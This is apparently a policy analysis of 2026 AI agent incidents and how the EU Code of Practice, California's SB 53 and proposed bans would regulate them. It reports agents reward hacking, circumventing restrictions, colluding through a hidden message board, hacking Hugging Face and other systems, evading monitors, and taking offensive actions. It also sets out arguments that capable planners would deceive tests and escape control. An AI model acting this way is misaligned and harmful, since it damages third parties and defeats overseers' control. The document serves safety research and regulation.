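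OpenAI identified four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since an agent that has solved its task does not need to ask for help. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating.

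Many agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the further attacks did not raise their scores. An analyst using adversarial risk analysis could have predicted this behavior only by allowing for agents with false beliefs about the test.

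METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym, and that they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. This supports OpenAI's account of the agents' goals. But according to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. The explanation of how training produced the behaviour therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own analysis.

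Anthropic attributed most of its October cases to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. The company thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of them. It could test this by rerunning the tasks in a closed copy of the environment, with and without those instructions.

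### Ordinary faults or a persistent agent

Every case involved a fault, which people who favour an engineering explanation can cite, but most also involved an obstacle, so others can blame the agents' persistence.

| Case | Engineering fault | Obstacle the agent worked round |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | The agent lacked the usual safeguards but could reach real websites | Another agency's data was closed to it |
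| Hugging Face | Monitoring was off, and separate agents shared a service with security flaws | Many tasks had no known solution |
| Anthropic's October cases | Some tasks did not state their limits clearly | Claude could not finish the task as given |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | The test environment was online by mistake | None was needed, because Claude was following the exercise |

On the engineering reading, harm required an agent that attempted something, a connection to the outside, and nobody and nothing to stop it. An ordinary fault tree can represent this, and removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the harm. Companies knew how to look for missing monitors and unintended connections. The cybersecurity tests fit this reading best. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that "the cause was not a model deciding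 to break out."

OpenAI has experimental evidence that safeguards matter. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is weaker, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation.

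But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. If one run in 50 compromised infrastructure under test conditions (an invented figure), one in 5,000 would still do so with the safeguards, or 200 in a million runs.

Anthropic's follow-up also shows that the faulty connection was only part of the explanation. Its researchers edited a transcript from one of the cybersecurity tests to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and still took offensive actions. Fixing the connection would have prevented the original harm without revealing this tendency.

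The best evidence for the second reading is what happened at OpenAI after the outage in early July. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to greater access and rebuilt the shared service, which also erased the message board. OpenAI's timeline dates the rebuild to 8 July, the same date it gives for the agents creating a new message board and regaining internet access by a different route. The agents switched routes, like the attacker in the earlier three-route example. However, the people leading the response did not understand what the message board was for, so this did not test a well-informed defence.

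METR and others had described the tendency in advance, so some supporters of this reading overstate the case when they argue that the incidents were unpredictable. Persistence also has its own causes, and OpenAI's training data suggest that rewarded cheating was one of them. A list of faults would still have missed the particular sequence of flaws, messages and targets.

Causal analysis could therefore have justified turning on the monitors and separating the agents, and those two measures might have been enough. But it would have been a poor way to estimate how much safer OpenAI became by closing one route.

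### What the public record leaves out

The companies largely controlled how all three cases became public, and the law gave them considerable latitude. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers found other activity, tracing more than 15,000 edits on a little-used German programming wiki to AI agents, which used its pages to share tips on cheating and hiding from monitors. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

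A company can miss incidents even when it searches its own records. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

These figures do not give a reliable rate. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because the wider search included many transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. To estimate how often agents work round obstacles, assessors would need to know in how many runs an agent met an obstacle it could get round, and in how many of those it stopped. The companies have published detailed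 accounts of the runs that went wrong, but they have not published those counts.

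## What the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53 require

The EU and California both require the largest AI developers to assess severe risks, including some forms of loss of control, and to report certain incidents. Neither requires AI companies to publish how often their agents meet an obstacle and how often they work round it. The EU's rules are in the AI Act and in a voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the Act. California's are in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53).

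### What is enforceable in December 2026

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. In June 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it can also have a model withdrawn, but that its AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those are not enough.

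The fines are for breaking the Act, not the Code. A company that follows the Code is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act, while one that doesn't must show compliance another way. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025) and provides for civil penalties. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that the state will discover many violations, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

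### Rules that start from an intended purpose

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is part of certain products that the EU already regulates for safety, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The provider must identify the risks of the intended use and of any reasonably foreseeable misuse. This suits a program that marks exams, because the assessor can tell from its purpose whom it affects and which mistakes matter.

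An agent is useful because it does whatever its user needs. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) points out that "helping users" is too broad a purpose to reveal any particular risk, while a narrower one would misdescribe the system. Faroldi contrasts a coffee machine, which people can misuse in only a few ways, with a coding agent, which can combine actions in sequences its developers never anticipated. Faroldi accepts that a modified product assessment can still work for an agent confined to a closed environment.

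In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a general-purpose system will count unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if those materials suggest such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This would make it harder for a company to avoid the rules by describing its agent vaguely, but it wouldn't help an assessor list the foreseeable misuses. Software development is not one of the eight high-risk areas, so an agent sold only for coding could fall outside the high-risk rules even if it can change the systems that train future models.

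### Loss of control in the Code

The Code's safety chapter covers only the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting expected it to apply to between five and 15 companies. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each company to identify the severe risks from its model, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company has to add safeguards and repeat the process.

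Every company has to examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals as possible sources. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of loss of control, even though the term now appears in several laws and company policies.

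The Code also lists possible sources of risk:

- The capabilities include long-term planning, evading oversight and recognising an evaluation.
- The propensities include "goal-pursuing", power-seeking and colluding with other AI systems.
- The affordances and other circumstances include access to tools and to other AI systems, and the degree of human oversight.

These lists partly fill the gap that Ziosi and colleagues found in companies' own frameworks, which paid less systematic attention to affordances. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also describes them as an improvement on companies' existing practice.

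Technical standards could eventually add detail, because the Code allows companies to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. Faroldi wants the European and international standards bodies to develop a separate method for agents, which would estimate the probability that an agent breaks a stated rule, such as a ban on deception, at any point in a long series of actions. This method would count violations however they came about, but someone would still have to write the rules.

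Propensities matter less when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, the company must define risk levels by capabilities and may add propensities. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one gets around restrictions in one run out of 1,000 and the other in one out of ten. A company that defines its levels only by capabilities would put both models at the same level. It would still have to consider the difference in its final decision, which must take account of everything the analysis found and include a safety margin.

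### Measure 3.3 and the "state of the art"

Measure 3.3 requires companies to model each severe risk, using methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and building on scenarios they have already written. The Code's glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for "specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise. A company that follows the Code to comply with the law therefore has to do causal risk analysis. The scenario models and Bayesian networks described earlier would fit the definition, as would the loss scenarios from STPA.

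Adversarial risk analysis would fit Measure 3.3 too, but the measure doesn't specifically require a company to work out how an agent would respond to a new safeguard. Other parts of the Code come closer, requiring companies to set a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" and to test safeguards under adversarial pressure. But the Code's examples are jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning, in which people attack the model. A company could run those tests properly without asking which route its own agent would take if a safeguard blocked its first choice.

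The testing rules are better suited to routes that nobody has listed. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour, and an appendix requires testers to minimise the risk that the model deceives them or hides its abilities. Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but a qualitative score such as "moderate" is enough. They can therefore comply without calculating a probability of loss of control, which Carlucci and colleagues think cannot yet be done reliably.

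The Code is less clear about which methods are good enough. Its glossary defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as the methods that providers accept as the best available. Neither definition includes a named method or a test for whether a method has reached the forefront. If most companies used scenario models and a university group published a promising way of simulating an agent's choices, a company could call the new method either the state of the art or an experiment.

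The company must be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks, so officials can challenge a weak one. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that officials can do this well without timely information about current agents. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff across all its work in late 2025, whereas the Code's lead drafters wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. Gardhouse and colleagues put the office's base pay for senior technical staff at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR.

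### Outside evaluation

The Code normally requires a company to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for each severe risk before releasing it. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company, and the company must give them adequate time and access. Their access can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

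METR's assessment of four companies was voluntary. Even under the Code, a company can go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it has to explain this to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty. The public may learn much less than the AI Office, because companies need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

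A company can also skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no change in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. If further training made a model more likely to work round restrictions but left its scores unchanged, a company that hadn't noticed could use the exemption and skip the evaluation that might have revealed the change.

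### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Most of the duties relevant here fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, as archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident.

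The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Loss of control is therefore a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if it could contribute to harm on that scale, whereas the Code treats it as a severe risk in itself.

The words "single incident" exclude some gradual harms. Agents that escaped control could cause 30 separate losses of $50 million each, or $1.5 billion in total, without any one loss meeting the law's threshold. The law also describes a model that *evades* control, which fits a rogue agent better than a company whose staff gradually stop checking what an agent does.

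SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The law doesn't prescribe a method for any of these. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside assessment.

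The developer also has to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

### A coding agent inside the company

Suppose a company that is covered by SB 53 and has signed the Code gives its engineers a new coding agent on 2 October and plans to release the underlying model to customers in January. The agent can run commands, edit the company's code and exchange messages with other agents.

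The Code requires the full assessment before the model goes on the market. During development and internal use, the company has to run lighter tests at points it chooses, such as when staff first get access. These tests do not have to meet the Code's standards of rigour. The agent could therefore spend most of three months changing the company's codebase before any outside evaluator examined it. The Code's security rules offer some earlier protection, because they cover sabotage and theft by AI models as well as by people. They require sandboxes to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out of the company, and checks for tampering with training data.

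By January, the company would need risk scenarios, a model of the risk pathways, open-ended tests, an estimate of each risk and, normally, an outside evaluation. Neither capability benchmarks nor a fault tree would be enough alone. The company could meet the pathway requirement with an STPA study of its engineering department or with an event tree that gives the agent fixed probabilities.

Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments before deciding to use a model extensively internally. Capability tests alone might satisfy the law if the framework says the company relies on them. An assessment of means, motive and opportunity like METR's would also be acceptable, but it would be optional. If the company's summaries are due on 1 October and 1 January, the state won't receive one that covers the new agent until 91 days after engineers start using it.

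| Hazard in the example | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies its own weights out of the company | Covered by the security rules and by the duty to report serious breaches | The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights. A theft is reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| The agent switches off a monitor to finish a task | Part of loss of control, but not necessarily a reportable incident | The framework must cover evasion of oversight |
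| Agents pass one another ways round a restriction | Collusion is a listed source of risk | Not named separately |
| Staff widen the agent's permissions a little each week | A material change requires a new assessment, but each step may be too small to count | Not named separately |

A careful company could examine all four hazards under either the EU Code of Practice or SB 53. The last is the easiest to miss, because neither document requires anyone to add up the small exceptions.

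### Which incidents companies must report

The Code's reporting deadlines run from the day a company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The first report must describe the harm and the chain of events. A final report, due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident, adds an analysis of the root causes. This analysis can be difficult when agents are involved because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, the harm may come from the combination of a model, tools and settings that different companies control.

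SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat its controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

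Whether OpenAI had to report the 2026 Medicare breach depends on these definitions. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so if the Code's five-day limit applied, it had to tell the AI Office by 17 August, more than three weeks before it told Services Australia. But the Code doesn't define how serious a breach has to be, so this one may not have counted. SB 53 probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

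The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. The agents defeated some of OpenAI's controls, but SB 53 covers this only if they also deceived the developer. Lawyers could also argue about whether a hacking test was "designed to elicit this behavior", since SB 53 excludes such tests. The Code of Practice and SB 53 both direct these reports to public authorities, so neither would have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face or Services Australia, although other laws might.

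Under the Code, a near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. A company has to consider near misses when it updates its risk assessment, and when it reports a serious incident, it has to include any pattern of near misses that seems connected. It doesn't have to report near misses separately, so an agent that gets round a restriction without doing damage might go unreported.

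Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to have continuous information about how agents behave in use, and suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool what companies already report. California will start smaller, by requiring its Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report from January 2027 with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

### Regulating the model or what the agent does

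Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act's basic mistake is to regulate a technical artefact, a model or system whose risks can be identified when it goes on the market. An agent's risk also depends on its tools, its permissions and the other systems around it, and these can change afterwards without triggering stricter duties. The makers of the tools may fall outside the Act's main categories. Gardhouse and colleagues see California's focus on the developer as a partial improvement, but warn that it leaves out smaller companies with capable agents. SB 53 also still depends on the artefact, since it applies only to developers of models above a computing threshold.

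*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to an assumption that whoever is responsible for an activity can foresee and control its risks. The user of an agent sets its goal but leaves it to choose the means. The developer may know how the model tends to fail without knowing how a bank will use it, and the bank may know how it will use the model without knowing how the model tends to fail. This is less of a problem in the coding example, where one company is both developer and user.

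The criticism is stronger against the high-risk rules than against the Code, which requires companies to test a model with the tools it is likely to have, monitor it after release, and update their report if its affordances change materially. Faroldi replies that the Code's safeguards are still those of product safety, such as filtering inputs and outputs, and can miss a harmful series of individually innocent actions. But Faroldi's list leaves out some of the Code's examples, including incident monitoring for groups of agents and defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards. Companies can choose other safeguards, however, because the Code offers these only as examples.

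The case for open wording is that a fixed list of methods would soon be out of date. If researchers find a better way to predict how an agent responds to safeguards, the term "state of the art" can come to cover it without an amendment. The Code also recognises alternative methods that work at least as well and more efficiently. Its lead drafters proposed regular reviews, for example every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office. A company can also commit to more than the minimum. METR (2025) published an example framework, mapped to the Code's measures, that includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

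Open wording has a different effect in California, where a company that promises in its framework to test for propensities before internal use is legally obliged to do so. Because a company that promises only capability tests has less to comply with, the law may discourage companies from committing to newer and less certain methods.

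## Proposals for regulating agents whose safety testing may not show

Both the Code of Practice and SB 53 allow a company to build a model before finding out how dangerous it is. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a three-page article in *Science*, that this is the wrong order for one class of system. They propose that governments should not let developers build such systems.

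### The argument for a ban

The article is about long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is a system that learns by trial and error to earn rewards over a long period. Michael Cohen, the article's lead author, discussed the definition in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy.

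The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A sufficiently capable long-term planning agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.
2. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal this.
3. Nobody knows how to build an agent that could escape human control but would decline to.
4. Regulators should therefore stop developers from building such agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

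Cohen defended the first premise in an earlier paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Suppose, for example, that a manager rewards an agent by pressing a button after good work. The agent cannot tell from its experience whether the work or the button produces the reward. If it can easily find out, a capable agent will experiment, and it may discover that it can get more reward by controlling the button itself. It then has a reason to stop anyone from taking the button back. The chance of interference never falls to zero, so the agent can always use more resources to reduce it. The argument assumes that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do and has a workable plan for taking control.

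The second premise rests on a dilemma. If testers give an agent a real opportunity to escape, it may succeed, but if they give it a fake one, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well so that they release it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all capable agents are dangerous, meaning they would escape if they could. Dangerous agents fail 80% of the tests they mistake for real situations, and safe agents always pass. A pass then lowers the probability that an agent is dangerous from 50% to 17%. If dangerous agents recognise 90% of tests as tests and behave well in those, a pass lowers the probability only to 48%.

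Cohen also warned against relying on a test's good track record. Fake opportunities might expose dangerous agents for years, then fail on the first agent able to recognize them as fake.

### How the ban would work

Because an agent might hide its abilities, regulators would need a measure that it can't manipulate. Cohen and colleagues chose training resources. Their rule, quoted in Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), treats systems as "dangerously capable" if developers trained them "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities".

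Regulators would list the abilities an agent would need to escape and take over infrastructure. They would then estimate how much computing power and what kind of training could produce those abilities, and ban long-term planning agents above that level. A very large weather model would remain legal because it doesn't make plans, and so would a small program that plans delivery routes, because training it takes little computing power.

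Osogami points out that the article does not say how much is enough. In the interview, Cohen mentioned limits with from 20-odd to 30-odd zeros. That range includes the existing EU and Californian thresholds, as well as limits more than a million times higher.

Cohen and colleagues propose enforcing the ban through mandatory reporting and controls on production. For other countries, Cohen suggested treaties with compliance checks, or restrictions on access to the necessary hardware. Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, and would relax the ban once researchers could show that a capable planner was safe.

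### Testing the premises

The agents of 2026 only partly fit the first premise. In 2024, Cohen described language models trained on human feedback as weak reward-seekers that got most of their ability from imitating human text. OpenAI's agents later attacked Hugging Face to get a better score, which is closer to what the premise predicts. But METR had found no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power.

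The Hugging Face intrusion also bears on the second premise. It happened during a test, so testing a capable agent can cause the harm that testers want to prevent. But the test exposed a dangerous tendency, even though recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Cohen could reply that the premise concerns more capable agents. That would make the premise hard to refute, because anyone can say an agent failed a test only because it was not yet capable enough to hide its dangerous tendencies.

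Testers can also check whether an agent lacks an ability it would need to cause harm, or look for a hidden goal inside its network, but neither method is yet reliable enough to show that a very capable agent is safe.

Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless, or even "magnificent", and that the ban would stop some of these. Better research could lead to fewer mistakes, but Cohen thinks it is too risky for governments to wait for a precise boundary.

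The word "designed" also makes the definition's scope unclear. A company might train a model to predict text, then reward it for completing longer and longer tasks, without intending to design a planner. Regulators may miss this model if they go by the company's intentions, but going by what models can do may lead them to ban most advanced coding agents. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as a long time horizon.

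Training compute is easier to measure. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold.

Osogami objects that this figure leaves out the computing an agent does after training. An agent might compare thousands of plans before each action, which would make it much more capable without changing its training compute. A limit on computing during use wouldn't work well either. Agents can share the work or reuse stored results, and an agent that learns from its own searches may later need much less computing to make equally good plans.

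*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence. This could help regulators distinguish a capable planner from a system that only answers difficult questions. But if regulators measured agency by observing behaviour, an agent might be able to hide it, which is the problem the training threshold was meant to avoid.

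### Why simple models may not help

If experiments are too dangerous, researchers could try to settle the question with mathematical models. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine whether this could work for the extreme claim that virtually any goal, pursued far enough, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true, and ask only what a model would need to contain to test an argument for it.

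They explain the idea with a rocket. Alice points it at the Moon, and Bob objects that the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. A model with a stationary Moon can't settle their disagreement, however precise it is. By the same reasoning, a useful model of extinction risk needs at least these features:

- The things people care about, such as happiness, can't be basic labels. If an agent simply chooses between "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying a goal.
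- The agent can alter or dismantle almost any part of its environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has a way round restrictions, such as manipulating people, copying itself, tampering with the restriction or exploiting something its designers didn't know about.

A rigorous proof also requires experts to work out the agent's best or nearly best strategies, and each feature on the list makes that harder. They can do it for some forms of poker, but a poker program can't dismantle its surroundings. The real world has all the features but is far too complicated for this kind of analysis. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk of extinction from AI might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

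The chess example has the same limitation as the poker one, because a chess engine can surprise its opponent but can't change the rules. Chess therefore illustrates why an agent's route to its goal is hard to predict, but not whether restrictions on the agent would hold.

This reasoning weakens the case for a ban as well as the case against it. Cohen's first premise comes from a simplified account of an agent and its reward, which can't firmly establish the danger if simple models can't rule it out.

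Kovarik and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. The claim they examine assumes unlimited power to pursue a goal, which may be impossible in practice. Researchers might learn something by dividing the question into smaller ones and studying each with a manageable model. Less extreme harms, such as an agent breaking into another company's servers, are already visible without a model.

### Limits on autonomous operation

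Four other proposals would have regulators measure something other than training resources.

| Proposal | What a regulator would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Ban on capable long-term planners | Training resources, and whether a system plans over a long horizon |
| Limits on autonomous operation | How many actions an agent takes before a person intervenes, and the safety record of shorter runs |
| Non-agentic AI | Whether a system pursues goals, and how accurately it estimates the probability of harm |
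| Management of instrumental goals | How far ahead an agent plans, and which actions are open to it |
| Disclosure of operating data | How well a company's safeguards are working over time |

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take on its own. Developers can exclude actions that are dangerous in themselves, but thousands of individually harmless actions might still add up to a catastrophe. In the simplest version of the rule, if there is good evidence that all sequences of up to 99 actions are very low-risk, an agent may take 100 before it has to consult a person. A company would tell the regulator which actions its agent can take, how many it may take in a row, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

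The rule doesn't require anyone to list the ways a disaster could happen or to know the agent's goal, and it also covers agents that become more capable by thinking for longer. But the evidence would be thin, because an agent with only 20 possible actions has 3.2 million possible sequences of five actions and about 10 trillion of ten, so a company could observe only a tiny fraction of the longer ones. Osogami also notes that an agent might behave harmlessly until a particular date. Its record on shorter runs would then be misleading for the same reason as a passed test.

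Actions are hard to count because one command can start a program that does thousands of things, so Osogami suggests that regulators might count only actions with a real effect outside the agent. Several agents working together need a joint limit. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had been allowed 100 actions, they could have taken 120,000 between them. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance, and leaves open how to make sure an agent stops at its limit.

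The rule's frequent stops would also remove much of the benefit of agents that can complete long software projects. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy. If reviewers approved each continuation without looking closely, the stops would delay the company's work and add little safety.

### AI that answers questions instead of acting

A ban would mean giving up less if other systems could provide some of the same benefits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper led by Bengio with Cohen among its co-authors, proposes one such system, called Scientist AI. One part would develop theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goal to pursue in the world. Researchers could use it to develop hypotheses and design experiments.

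Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause various kinds of harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. If a company set the limit at one in 10,000 and the estimate was one in 2,000, the agent could not go ahead. A good guardrail could block a harmful action even if no assessor had thought of the way it would cause harm. But to check the estimates, a regulator would need to know how often such actions really cause harm, and nobody has that data for catastrophes.

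The regulator would also have to confirm that the system had not become an agent. Predictions can influence events, for example when a forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the world, and training it towards an objective that doesn't depend on what happens after it answers.

These precautions would not control what people do with the answers. Someone could repeatedly ask which action was most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out and report the result, and the person and the system together would behave like an agent. A regulator would have to look at how people use the system as well as how it works. Scientist AI is also still a research plan, so governments can't yet count on it to replace the agents they might ban.

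### Shorter horizons and fewer options

Willem Fourie, in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, argues that instrumental goals are structural features of advanced AI systems, so people have to manage them and can't remove them like software bugs. He uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, in which something is necessary only given a certain goal, as bricks and beams are for building a house. In the same way, an agent that has to pursue a goal for a long time with limited resources may need to acquire more of them, even if no designer asked it to.

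Fourie adds that similar behaviour can arise by accident. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market to buy vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. An agent's training, instructions and surroundings can also combine in ways nobody planned, so designers can't predict every case.

Fourie advises limiting the actions available to an agent and, at least in the short term, how far ahead it plans. An agent that has to finish a report by this evening has less use for a secret store of computing power than one that has to maximise profits over ten years. Fourie doesn't give a maximum planning horizon or say which actions to exclude, so a regulator would have to set those limits itself.

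Cohen has described a stricter design, in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it receives during that session. The session ends before the door opens, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the world outside. The person can take useful answers out of the room, but Cohen acknowledges that such an agent could not interact quickly with the rest of the economy.

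A short planning horizon alone would not have prevented the Medicare breach, in which the agent was working on a single research task. Removing its ability to send arbitrary requests to real websites might have. For agents like this one, limiting what they can do is probably more useful than limiting how far ahead they plan.

### Operating data in two tiers

Carlucci and colleagues would have regulators look at the company's safeguards as well as its agent. Safeguards can weaken gradually, so they recommend that companies regularly report figures such as:

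- the share of agent activity that the company monitors
- the time between an alert and somebody intervening
- the amount of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity, along with the quality of a sample of reviews
- the number and age of exceptions to the agent's permissions and sandbox restrictions

Because some of these figures could help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues propose two tiers of disclosure. The public would see combined or redacted figures, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or an outside firm, would receive the full data in confidence.

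Suppose reviewers at a company have 600 hours a week to check code. In January its agents submit 2,000 changes a week, which leaves 18 minutes for each. By June they submit 6,000, which leaves six minutes. Without knowing anything about the agents' goals, an auditor could see that reviews had probably become less thorough. Current laws generally don't require companies to disclose this kind of data.

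The auditor could not tell from the figures how much review is enough, and Carlucci and colleagues set no minimum. A fall in alerts could also mean either that the agent is behaving better or that it has learned to avoid the monitors. But this proposal requires the least new science, since a company can count its permission exceptions today.

### The precautionary principle

A ban on capable planners would require governments to act before anyone had demonstrated how the planners would cause harm. The usual legal justification is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* appeals to this principle and cites its application to research that makes pathogens more dangerous and to large-scale climate interventions.

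Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible but can't put a likelihood on, and threats whose existence scientists dispute. They place human extinction from AI in the third group and argue that the precautionary principle covers it too.

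They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about the principle's exact content. Even if their argument is right, a duty to reduce the risk doesn't determine whether a government should ban capable planners, limit their autonomy or require disclosure.

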